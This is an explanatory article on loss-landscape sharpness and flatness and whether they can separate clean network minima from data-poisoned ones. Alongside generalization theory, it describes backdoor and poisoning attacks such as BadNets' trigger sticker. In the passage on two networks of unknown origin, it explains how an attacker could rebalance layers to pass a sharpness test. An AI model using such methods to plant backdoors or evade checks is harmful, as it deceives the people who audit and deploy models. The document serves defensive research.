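# Sharpness and flatness as criteria for telling good minima from poisoned ones

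## What do sharp, flat and poisoned minima mean?

In machine learning, a minimum is a setting of a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, from which no small change lowers the model's error on its training data. A minimum is sharp if the error rises quickly when the weights move slightly away from it, and flat if the error hardly rises. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether networks at flat minima do better on new data. Data poisoning is tampering with the examples a model trains on. An attacker can use it to lead a network to a minimum where the network fits all the untampered examples but behaves badly on other inputs. The sharpness or flatness of such a poisoned minimum might reveal it, even though the error on the untampered training examples does not.

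### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes an output from an input and a list of weights, w, which can number from thousands to hundreds of billions. Training changes w step by step to lower the loss L(w), which measures how wrong the network's answers are, averaged over examples. For classifiers, the usual loss on each example is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when the correct class gets probability 0.99, and about 4.6 when it gets 0.01.

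The gradient, g, lists the slope of the loss along each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero or nearly zero. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, its gradient under cross-entropy loss can approach zero but never reach it, because scaling up the network's outputs always lowers the loss a little further.

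A zero gradient leaves open what the loss does a short distance away. That depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives, whose entries give the change in the slope along one weight as another weight moves. For a small step d,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the middle term vanishes and the curvature term remains. If the curvature along a direction is positive, the loss rises on both sides of the point; if it is negative, the loss falls on both sides, and the point is not a minimum in that direction. If the curvature is zero, higher-order terms determine whether the loss rises, falls or stays level. A stationary point with positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others is a saddle. Large networks have many nearly level directions, so what people call a minimum is usually more like a stretch of valley floor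 than the bottom of a bowl.

### Measures of sharpness

The Hessian of a network with n weights has n eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) gives the largest eigenvalue and the trace as the prevalent notions of sharpness. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. If the step size exceeds roughly 2 divided by this eigenvalue, plain gradient descent overshoots and the loss goes up, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues and reflects the average curvature over random directions.

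*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines two further measures, both based on how much the loss rises when the weights are changed by a controlled amount. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise over all moves of length at most ρ. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise after adding independent random noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight. Variants of both measures scale the change to the size of each weight. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) used an early measure similar to worst-case sharpness, based on the highest loss inside a small box around the solution, because calculating eigenvalues then took too much computation.

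For small ρ, the four measures reduce to two. At a minimum, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, and average-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the trace. The worst-case formula holds only at a stationary point. On a slope, the worst move is uphill and the loss rises by about ρ times the length of the gradient, so the result depends little on curvature. The average-case formula also holds on a slope, because random noise goes uphill as often as downhill.

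The two that remain can disagree badly. Take two bowls in a space of 1,000 weights. The first has curvature 100 in one direction and is level in the other 999; the second has curvature 1 in all of them. The largest eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so the first bowl is a hundred times sharper. The traces are 100 and 1,000, so the second is ten times sharper. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rises are 0.5 and 0.005 and the average-case rises 0.5 and 5. (An average can exceed a worst case here because noise of 0.1 on each of 1,000 weights adds up to a move more than 3 long.)

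Sharpness also depends on the distance over which it is measured. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, prove that estimating curvature by comparing the loss at a point with the loss a distance ε to either side gives a weighted average of the true curvature along that segment, with the most weight at the center. A surface with fine ripples on a broad, gentle slope can therefore count as sharp at a tiny radius and flat at a larger one. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compute the trace and the largest eigenvalue both at the point itself and over a finite distance, and treat the two versions as different measurements. A claim that one minimum is sharper than another is incomplete without the measure and the radius.

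### Estimating curvature in a large network

The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so nobody writes it out. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software library for Hessian computations, uses methods that need only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector v. That product is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights move along v. One can compute it by differentiating g·v with respect to the weights, or by computing the gradient a small step away in each direction along v and dividing the difference by the distance between the two points. Either method takes about as much computation as one or two ordinary gradients.

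Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian H, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector's component along every eigendirection by that direction's eigenvalue, so the vector gradually aligns with the steepest direction. A random start is poor in high dimensions because, as *Taming Curvature* (2026) points out, its component along the wanted direction is only about 1/√n for n weights, or one part in ten thousand for a hundred million weights. To estimate the trace, one draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s, computes vᵀHv, and averages over several draws. The products of different entries average out to zero and the square of each entry is 1, which leaves the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, the trace.

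Researchers disagree somewhat about how far direct measurement scales. Kalra and colleagues call it prohibitive for large language models, since power iteration and similar methods can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products and the fastest attention code often lacks second derivatives. Granziol and Juarev avoid second derivatives by taking differences of gradients, and computed eigenvalue distributions for open language models of up to 100 billion parameters. One product for a 32-billion-parameter model took them about 22 seconds on eight GPUs. Numerical precision limits this approach, however. They estimate typical errors near 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training.

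Kalra and colleagues propose a substitute that needs less compute, called critical sharpness. It is 2 divided by the size of the largest step along the current training update that does not raise the loss. Finding that step takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The measure needs an update direction, and there is hardly any update at a stationary point, so it seems better suited to monitoring a training run than to examining a finished network.

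### Two kinds of poisoning

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants. Indiscriminate attacks, which most of the security literature calls availability poisoning, aim to raise the error on ordinary, clean inputs. Backdoor attacks plant a response to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can later add to an input. (Targeted attacks, a smaller category, cause errors on a few particular clean inputs.)

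Attacks on spam filters are an everyday example of availability poisoning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it turns up in spam. They sent it messages containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The messages really were spam, so the filter trained on them as spam and began to treat ordinary words as signs of it. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. SpamBayes is not a neural network and has no loss landscape of the kind described above, but availability attacks on neural networks have the same aim and the same weakness, which is that people notice them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) observes that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning.

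Tests on held-out clean data do not reveal a good backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on images that included stop signs with a small yellow square added and the label changed to "speed limit". The detector's average accuracy on held-out clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered images, so a buyer who checked it on such images would have had no reason to reject it. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

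### Four losses, each with its own Hessian

A loss is an average over some set of examples, and with poisoning there are four sets to keep apart:

- The clean training loss averages over the untampered examples in the training sample.
- The clean test loss averages over new, untampered examples from the same source.
- The poisoned training loss averages over everything the victim trains on, tampered examples included.
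- The triggered loss averages over inputs that carry the trigger, scored against the label the attacker wants.

The choice of label matters in the last of these because a successfully backdoored network has a low loss on triggered inputs by the attacker's labels and a high one by the true labels. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) makes a related distinction between the distribution of inputs on which an attacker wants to do harm and the one on which the network should keep working normally. In availability poisoning, the attacker targets the natural data and has no normal performance to preserve. A backdoor attacker targets the same data with the trigger added, while preserving the network's performance on the natural data.

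All four losses are functions of the same weights, and each has its own value, gradient and Hessian at any setting of those weights. If a share p of the training set is poison, the poisoned training loss is (1 − p) times the clean training loss plus p times the loss on the tampered examples, and the gradients and Hessians combine in the same proportions. The gradient of the poisoned training loss can therefore be zero because the weighted gradients from the clean and tampered examples cancel, even though neither is zero. A network with enough weights can often fit both groups, in which case both gradients shrink to zero and the point is also stationary for the clean training loss. The curvatures can still differ, since moving the weights in a direction that breaks the backdoor may raise the triggered loss steeply without changing the clean loss.

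Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured these Hessians separately in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defenses. They computed the largest eigenvalue and the trace for each backdoored network, once on clean images and once on poisoned ones, and the results differed at the same weights. They caution that the measurement on poisoned images makes no sense after a defense has removed the backdoor, because the network is then no longer near a stationary point of the loss on those images. Curvature can also be measured on data that wasn't used for training. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) reports it on held-out validation text.

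Computing the poisoned training loss requires the tampered data set, and computing the triggered loss requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have. Someone who receives a trained network and has some clean data can compute only the clean losses and their derivatives.

### Two networks that look alike on clean training data

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained two networks to read house numbers in street photographs. They trained one normally. For the other, they replaced the loss with 1 − β times the usual cross-entropy on the training set plus β times a reversed cross-entropy on a second set of images from the same source. The reversed cross-entropy is low when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The architecture, initial weights and other training settings were identical. Both networks classified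 100% of the training images correctly, but on test images the normal one scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. The experiment shows that such minima exist, but not how often they occur in practice, because most attackers can't rewrite the loss.

Suppose that two networks like these have equally low clean training loss and that the gradient of this loss is zero at both. Then no first-order measurement on the clean training sample can separate them. The natural next thing to try is curvature, the second-order term in the expansion of the loss.

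A fair comparison requires more than equal training accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare sharpness only between networks on the same loss surface, meaning the same architecture and data points. They also show that once a network classifies every training example correctly, its cross-entropy and sharpness can both keep shrinking toward zero. So if two networks have perfect training accuracy, one may look flatter only because it trained longer.

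The usefulness of a curvature test also depends on the kind of poisoning. With availability poisoning, a few hundred fresh labeled examples would expose a network that scores 28%, so a curvature test is useful only when such examples are missing or when it adds information to them. A backdoored network passes that check, because its clean test loss can be as low as its clean training loss and a defender without the trigger has no triggered inputs to test it on.

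## Why might a flat minimum generalize better?

A network generalizes if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. The idea that flat minima help networks generalize began in the 1990s as an argument about how many bits it takes to describe a network. It became popular only twenty years later, after experiments on image and speech classifiers, and its defenders now give several reasons for it.

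### Description length

Under the principle of minimum description length, the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. Hinton and van Camp applied this principle to neural networks in their 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. A year later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked a network's description length to the shape of its loss in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. Most later papers cite the longer version, their 1997 article "Flat Minima".

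A flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one because many of its weights can be given less precisely. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber quantify this with a box around the trained weights. Its sides are as long as they can be while the training error stays under a chosen tolerance everywhere inside it. The number of bits needed for the weights is then, up to a constant, minus the sum of the logarithms of the side lengths. If every side doubles, each weight needs one fewer bit.

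Fewer bits matter because short descriptions are scarce. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* gives the counting argument. Take a network that somebody chose before seeing n random training examples (from here on, n counts examples, not weights). The probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With b bits one can describe at most 2^b networks, so the probability that any of them is off by t is at most 2^b times as large. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network that fits in b bits has

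true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, there are 50,000 training examples, and δ is 0.05. If each weight tolerates an error of 0.001, storing it takes about 10 bits, and the last term is 0.26. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 reduces the storage to about 3.3 bits per weight and the last term to 0.15.

The argument works only if the code that turns bits into weights is fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise one could give the shortest code to whichever network happened to fit. The bit count also depends on the scale of the weights, and one can often rescale them without changing the function the network computes.

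Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained small networks to minimize the training error plus a multiple of the number of bits needed to describe the weights. One task had 200 training examples and enough noise that even the best possible classifier would get 9.27% of new cases wrong. Ten ordinary networks exceeded that error rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten trained for flatness exceeded it by at most 0.25. In the flat networks, all but one hidden unit had effectively switched off, and the remaining one had a weight of 30 or −30. It's hard to tell from this how much flatness contributed apart from the pruning.

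A Bayesian version of the argument uses volume instead of bits. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over weights drawn from a prior distribution. A broad minimum adds more to this average because the weights that fit the labels occupy a larger volume. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* uses this argument to explain why models that can memorize random labels still generalize on real ones, and finds the same pattern in linear models with fewer than a thousand parameters.

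### The large-batch experiments

Networks usually train on small batches of examples, each of which gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Practitioners had noticed that large batches led to worse test accuracy at a similar training loss. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Nitish Keskar and four colleagues looked for the cause by training six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set. They trained each version from five random starting points, using the Adam optimizer, until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

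They scored sharpness with the box measure described earlier, which gives the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. Inside the box, a weight w can move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). At a training loss near zero, a score of 925 means the loss rises by about 9.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
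|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
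| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate than the small-batch one all six times, but a larger gap in sharpness did not reliably mean a larger gap in accuracy. On MNIST, the large-batch solution was about 170 times sharper and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while on the shallow CIFAR-100 network it was only 9 times sharper and lost 3 points. Around the large-batch minima, the loss rose steeply in roughly 5% of the space of directions and was fairly level in most of the others.

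Keskar and colleagues think the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they reach one too wide to leave. To check this, they trained with small batches for 100 passes over the data, saved the weights after each pass, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Continuing from the first few points gave sharp solutions with no gain in accuracy. From later points, the large-batch runs ended in flatter places and tested better, apparently because the small-batch phase had already found a wide basin.

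Some of their results fit the hypothesis less well, because they show that a network can be sharp by this measure and still test well. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% test accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small batches. The large-batch network's sharpness was still 271, about twenty times that of the small-batch network in the table.

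Batch size also affects the number of weight updates, not just sharpness. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images makes about 195 updates with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) addressed this problem. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the accuracy gap to the small number of updates and closed it completely by adjusting that number. The survey also reports training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. The 2016 experiments therefore show that sharpness and test error were correlated under one training recipe, but not that sharpness caused the error.

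### Distance from the decision boundary

Huang and colleagues give a more visual explanation. A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions, each assigned to a class, and a small change to the weights shifts the borders between them. The minimum is flat if the training points lie far enough from the borders to keep their labels, and sharp if the borders run so close that many labels flip. When Huang and colleagues trained a small network to fit a two-dimensional spiral but fail on new points, its training points ended up on small islands of the right class or at the tips of narrow peninsulas. A new point just beside a training point would therefore fall in the wrong region.

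A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score w·x, and the sign of the score decides the class. Changing the weights by d changes the score by at most the length of d times the length of x. If every training point has a score of at least m on the correct side, and no input is longer than R, then every training point stays correctly classified under any weight change shorter than m/R.

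But doubling all the weights doubles both m and the tolerance without moving the border. Flatness in this sense measures the size of the scores, and it reflects distance from the border only if something limits the size of the weights. Formal margin bounds include such a limit. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a bound in which the true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a sampling term, plus 2/γ times a measure of how well the allowed networks can fit random labels. Allowing weights twice as large raises γ and that measure together, so the bound doesn't improve.

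We must also assume that new inputs of each class fall near the training inputs of that class, because a wide border around the training points is useful only if they do.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") treats flatness and the size of the weights in a single inequality. It applies to a random network, whose weights one draws from a distribution Q each time one uses it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

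expected test loss ≤ expected training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

- Both expectations are averages over weights drawn from Q, which can depend on the training data in any way. One usually centers Q on the trained weights.
- P is the prior, a distribution over weights that one must choose without looking at the training data.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero if Q and P are the same and grows as Q moves away from P or becomes narrower than P.
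- n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from one distribution.
- δ is the accepted chance that the training set is so unusual that the inequality fails.

This version of the bound requires a loss that lies between 0 and 1, as the error rate does. It doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

Suppose Q is a normal distribution centered on the trained weights w, and P is one centered on a fixed point w₀, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ², where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance between the two centers. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses two choices of w₀, the weights before training and zero. When w₀ is zero, the distance is the size of the trained weights, so larger weights give a larger KL divergence for the same σ.

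Flatness affects the bound through the expected training loss under weight noise of scale σ. This expected loss exceeds L(w) by the average-case sharpness, which is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian when σ is small and the loss is smooth. A larger σ shrinks the KL term but raises the expected training loss, and the rise is smaller at a flat minimum.

Suppose there are 50,000 examples, δ is 0.05 and the trained weights are 10 away from w₀. If the trace is 10, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the training loss by 0.05. The KL term is then 5,000 and the square root is 0.22. If the trace is 1,000, σ must be 0.01 to keep the same rise in loss. The KL term is then 500,000 and the square root is 2.2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Doubling the distance from w₀ at the flat minimum raises the square root from 0.22 to 0.45, so having weights far from w₀ can cancel much of the benefit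 of flatness.

Strictly, σ is part of P and has to be chosen in advance. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* avoids committing to a single choice by allowing fewer than 20,000 preset values of σ and making the bound hold for all of them at once, which adds only about 10 to the numerator under the square root.

A prior P of fixed width gives a second reason to want a wide Q. As *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) explains, the prior usually has some spread, so the divergence becomes large unless Q has some too. A normal Q a hundred times narrower than P adds about 4.1 to the divergence for every weight, even if their centers coincide. Dividing by ln 2 gives 5.9 bits per weight, so this is a smoother form of the description-length argument.

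Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) concluded from this analysis, in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, that sharpness alone can't ensure generalization and must be combined with the norm, or length, of the weights. Cheng and colleagues report that adding the norm better explained the differences between networks trained on true labels and on random ones in the paper's experiments, but call this evidence mainly qualitative.

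For years, bounds of this kind exceeded 1 for realistic networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, adjusted Q to minimize the bound and obtained meaningful bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that such bounds apply to the randomized networks, whose weights have been perturbed, and that the original network's error can differ. Extending the result to the original network also requires knowing that the test loss at w is not much higher than its average nearby.

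An upper bound on error that rises with sharpness gives flatter minima a better guarantee, but a sharp minimum with a poor guarantee may still do well on new data. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind, using its own measure of sharpness, and draws the stronger conclusion that flatter minima generalize better.

### When is flatness enough?

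*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) proves that large scores are a problem for the margin argument. It studies networks with a single number as input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The label y is 1 or −1, and the logistic loss for a score f is ln(1 + e^(−yf)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. Flatness means that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is small.

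For n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with any labels, one can construct a network with a score of exactly γ on the correct side at every training point. The largest eigenvalue of its loss Hessian is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 100 points, that expression is 4.5 at γ = 10 and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at γ = 30. The network gets flatter as it becomes more confident because the logistic loss has little curvature where the score is large. If some of the labels are noise, the network has memorized the noise and is confidently wrong about new cases. This can't happen with squared loss in the same setting, because every network that fits noisy labels exactly has to be sharp.

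Qiao and Wang also prove that small weights prevent such overfitting, whether or not the minimum is flat. If no score exceeds a fixed bound, the gap between training and test loss is at most of order (‖w‖²/n²)^(1/5), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the range of scores and inputs. The gap shrinks to zero with more data as long as ‖w‖ grows more slowly than n.

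Flatness adds something to this in regions where the true probability of each label is not too close to 0 or 1. There, the excess test loss (the amount above the lowest achievable) falls roughly as n^(−2/5), with n counting the examples in the region. That is nearly the best rate any method can reach for this class of problems, and it holds however many hidden units the network has. The theorem has a long list of conditions:

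- The training loss is twice differentiable at the solution, and its largest eigenvalue is at most 2 divided by the step size.
- The scores stay bounded, and the length of the weights grows more slowly than n by some fixed power.
- The true score function is bounded and its slope changes by a limited total amount.
- In the region concerned, the network fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does.

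The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such a solution. In simulations with up to 400 examples, gradient descent with a constant step size avoided the flat, overfitted networks, especially with more data.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) shows a different failure. It uses a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, and counts a minimum as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of it, for some ρ up to ½. For every training set size n, the paper constructs a problem where, with probability at least one half, the training loss has both a flat minimum and a sharp one. The flat minimum has a test loss well above the best possible, by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. The other minimum is as sharp as the smoothness of the loss permits and has the best possible test loss.

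In a simplified version, each example is a random string of 0s and 1s, with one digit for every weight, and an example penalizes a weight only if its digit there is 1. The probability that none of the n training examples penalizes a given weight is 2^(−n), so with 2^n weights there is about a 63% chance that at least one is never penalized. The training loss is flat along that weight, but half of all new examples penalize it. Keeping this chance the same as n grows takes exponentially more weights, and 20 examples require more than a million. The same problem also has flat minima that generalize well. The loss can therefore be flat in a direction either because the solution is robust or because the training data lack evidence about that direction.

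Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, object that this depends on digit-like inputs and a handcrafted loss, and would hardly ever happen with normally distributed inputs. They prove a positive result for multi-index models, in which the label is an unknown function of the input's components along a few directions, plus noise. The learner is a network with one hidden layer and squared loss. Its activation is homogeneous of degree c, meaning multiplying the input by a positive number a multiplies the output by a^c, with c = 1 for ReLU and c = 2 for squaring. Rescaling the layers of such a network changes its sharpness without changing its outputs, so they compare each network in its flattest rescaled form, measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

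The first result is about networks that fit the training data exactly but have a large test loss because their hidden units point away from the directions that matter. Even in its flattest form, such a network has a sharpness about n^(c/(c+1)) times the lowest possible value, where n is the number of training examples. For ReLU this factor is √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples. The theorem requires as many examples as input dimensions, a number of hidden units proportional to the number of examples, hidden units that are not too alike, and an unknown function that grows at a rate matching the activation.

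The second result is that every network within a constant factor of the lowest possible sharpness generalizes. It covers sums of functions that each depend on one direction, and requires at least twice as many hidden units as examples. A small network of the same type must also approximate the true function almost perfectly, and the standard deviation of the label noise must shrink faster than 1/n, a condition real labels rarely meet. In simulations on single-direction data with 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the flattest solution generalized for every activation Vardhan and colleagues tried except ReLU.

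The second theorem is also about the flattest networks, and a network that is merely flat may still fail to generalize. Applying the theorem to a trained network requires comparing its measured trace with the lowest trace possible for that architecture and data. That minimum is known in this model but generally not outside it.

### The same distribution for measuring and judging

All of these arguments connect the loss on a sample to the loss on new data from the same source. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's version of this link is their "closeness" assumption that every minimum of the training error lies near weights that training on the true relation would favor. Without this assumption, fitting the sample may not reduce the error on the true relation. The margin argument requires new inputs to fall near the training inputs. The PAC-Bayes bound in *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) uses the same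 distribution to generate the training examples and define the test loss. Vardhan and colleagues draw training and test inputs from the same normal distribution, and Qiao and Wang mostly judge the network on new labels at the same inputs it trained on. Flatness of the clean training loss can therefore be evidence about the clean test loss. Inputs with a backdoor trigger come from a different distribution, and none of these arguments limits the loss on them.

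## Can sharpness change while the network's behavior stays the same?

Nearly every sharpness measure described so far can change while the network's behavior stays the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the largest eigenvalue and the trace of a ReLU network's loss Hessian can grow without limit while the network's output stays the same on every input. The proof uses the fact that many different weight settings compute the same function. The loss is equally low at all of them, but its curvature can differ greatly.

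### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one ReLU unit and two weights, f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x). Its only training example is x = 1 with target y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive weights,

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Every point on the curve gives the same function, which returns x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

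On this curve the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. It corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the network's output stays the same. The other eigenvalue equals the trace, w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). A move of length 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.011 from the first point and by about 0.5 from the second, where it can set w₂ to zero and make the network output zero for every input.

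Sharpness has a minimum on this curve but no upper limit. Since (w₁ − w₂)² can't be negative, w₁² + w₂² is at least 2w₁w₂, which is 2 everywhere on the curve. Only the balanced solution (1, 1) reaches this minimum.

### Rescaling whole layers

Larger ReLU networks have the same redundancy, because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for any positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the output unchanged, provided the biases are adjusted to match. Dinh and colleagues show that this divides the loss gradient for the first layer by α and multiplies the gradient for the second by α, so a stationary point stays stationary. In the Hessian, the first layer's block is divided by α², the second layer's block is multiplied by α², and the mixed entries between the two layers stay the same.

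If the two blocks have traces T₁ and T₂, the trace after rescaling is T₁/α² + α²T₂. It grows without limit as α becomes very large or very small, and its minimum is 2√(T₁T₂). Qiao and Wang therefore see the 2017 result as one-sided. It shows that a sharp network can generalize, since rescaling can sharpen a good network at will, but not that a flat network can fail. To show that, they needed the separate construction with very confident scores.

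Counting the directions of high curvature, instead of looking only at the sharpest one, doesn't avoid the problem. In a deeper network, shrinking every layer except the smallest and enlarging that one to compensate can leave the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that this can push at least r − m eigenvalues of the Hessian above any chosen value, where r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues at the original minimum and m is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

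The box measure from the large-batch experiments fails too. If the first layer's weights are all smaller than 0.001, the box contains a point where those weights are all zero and the output is constant. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar counterexample for the version of the measure that searches only a random subspace.

Volume fails as a measure of flatness in another way, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. In the two-weight network, consider the region where the loss stays below ε. At a given w₁, its width in the w₂ direction is 2√(2ε)/w₁. The area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 is therefore the same as the area between 10 and 100, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region has infinite volume for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer is all zeros. A measure of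 basin size or local volume therefore needs some limit on the weights, even if the cutoff is a KL divergence between outputs instead of a rise in loss.

### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues also argue, more generally, that changing the coordinates used to describe a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the network. Suppose w = g(η), where g is smooth and pairs each w with exactly one η. At a stationary point, the Hessian with respect to η is JᵀHJ, where H is the Hessian with respect to w and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. If w = 10η, every curvature is 100 times larger in the new coordinates. A function g that stretches the axis around one minimum but not around another can reverse which of the two is sharper.

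Weight normalization, a common training technique, allows sharpness to change while the network's behavior stays the same. It writes the weights feeding a unit as w = s·v/‖v‖, where s is their length and v gives their direction. Multiplying v by 10 leaves w unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore flatten a minimum without limit in these coordinates, or sharpen it.

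The argument from changing coordinates seems less damaging in practice than the one from layer rescaling. Two networks with the same architecture normally use the same coordinates, and nobody would measure the sharpness of one in w and the other in η. Layer rescaling can change sharpness without changing the network's behavior even when the coordinates are the same.

### Two networks of unknown origin

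Suppose a defender receives two networks, A and B, with the same architecture. Both fit the clean training data, but one is poisoned. The lowest sharpness that rescaling can reach is 2 for A and 20 for B. If both networks have balanced layers, B is ten times sharper. If B's layers are balanced but A's are as unbalanced as in the (10, 0.1) example, A is five times sharper. Either network can therefore have the higher raw curvature, regardless of which one is poisoned.

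An attacker who expects a sharpness test can balance the network's layers before handing it over. This takes little computation and lowers the sharpness to the minimum that rescaling can reach, without changing any predictions. A clean network whose owner never balanced it may then fail the test while the poisoned one passes. The defender can balance both networks before testing them, or use a measure that balancing doesn't change.

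### Does training avoid unbalanced weights?

One reply to the objection is that training rarely ends near points like (10, 0.1). In the two-weight network, the slope along w₁ is w₂(w₁w₂ − 1) and the slope along w₂ is w₁(w₁w₂ − 1). With very small steps, w₁² and w₂² therefore change at the same rate and their difference stays constant, so weights that start with similar magnitudes end with similar magnitudes. Larger steps also make it harder for training to end at (10, 0.1), because gradient descent can stay at a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. That limit is about 0.02 at (10, 0.1), compared with 1 at (1, 1).

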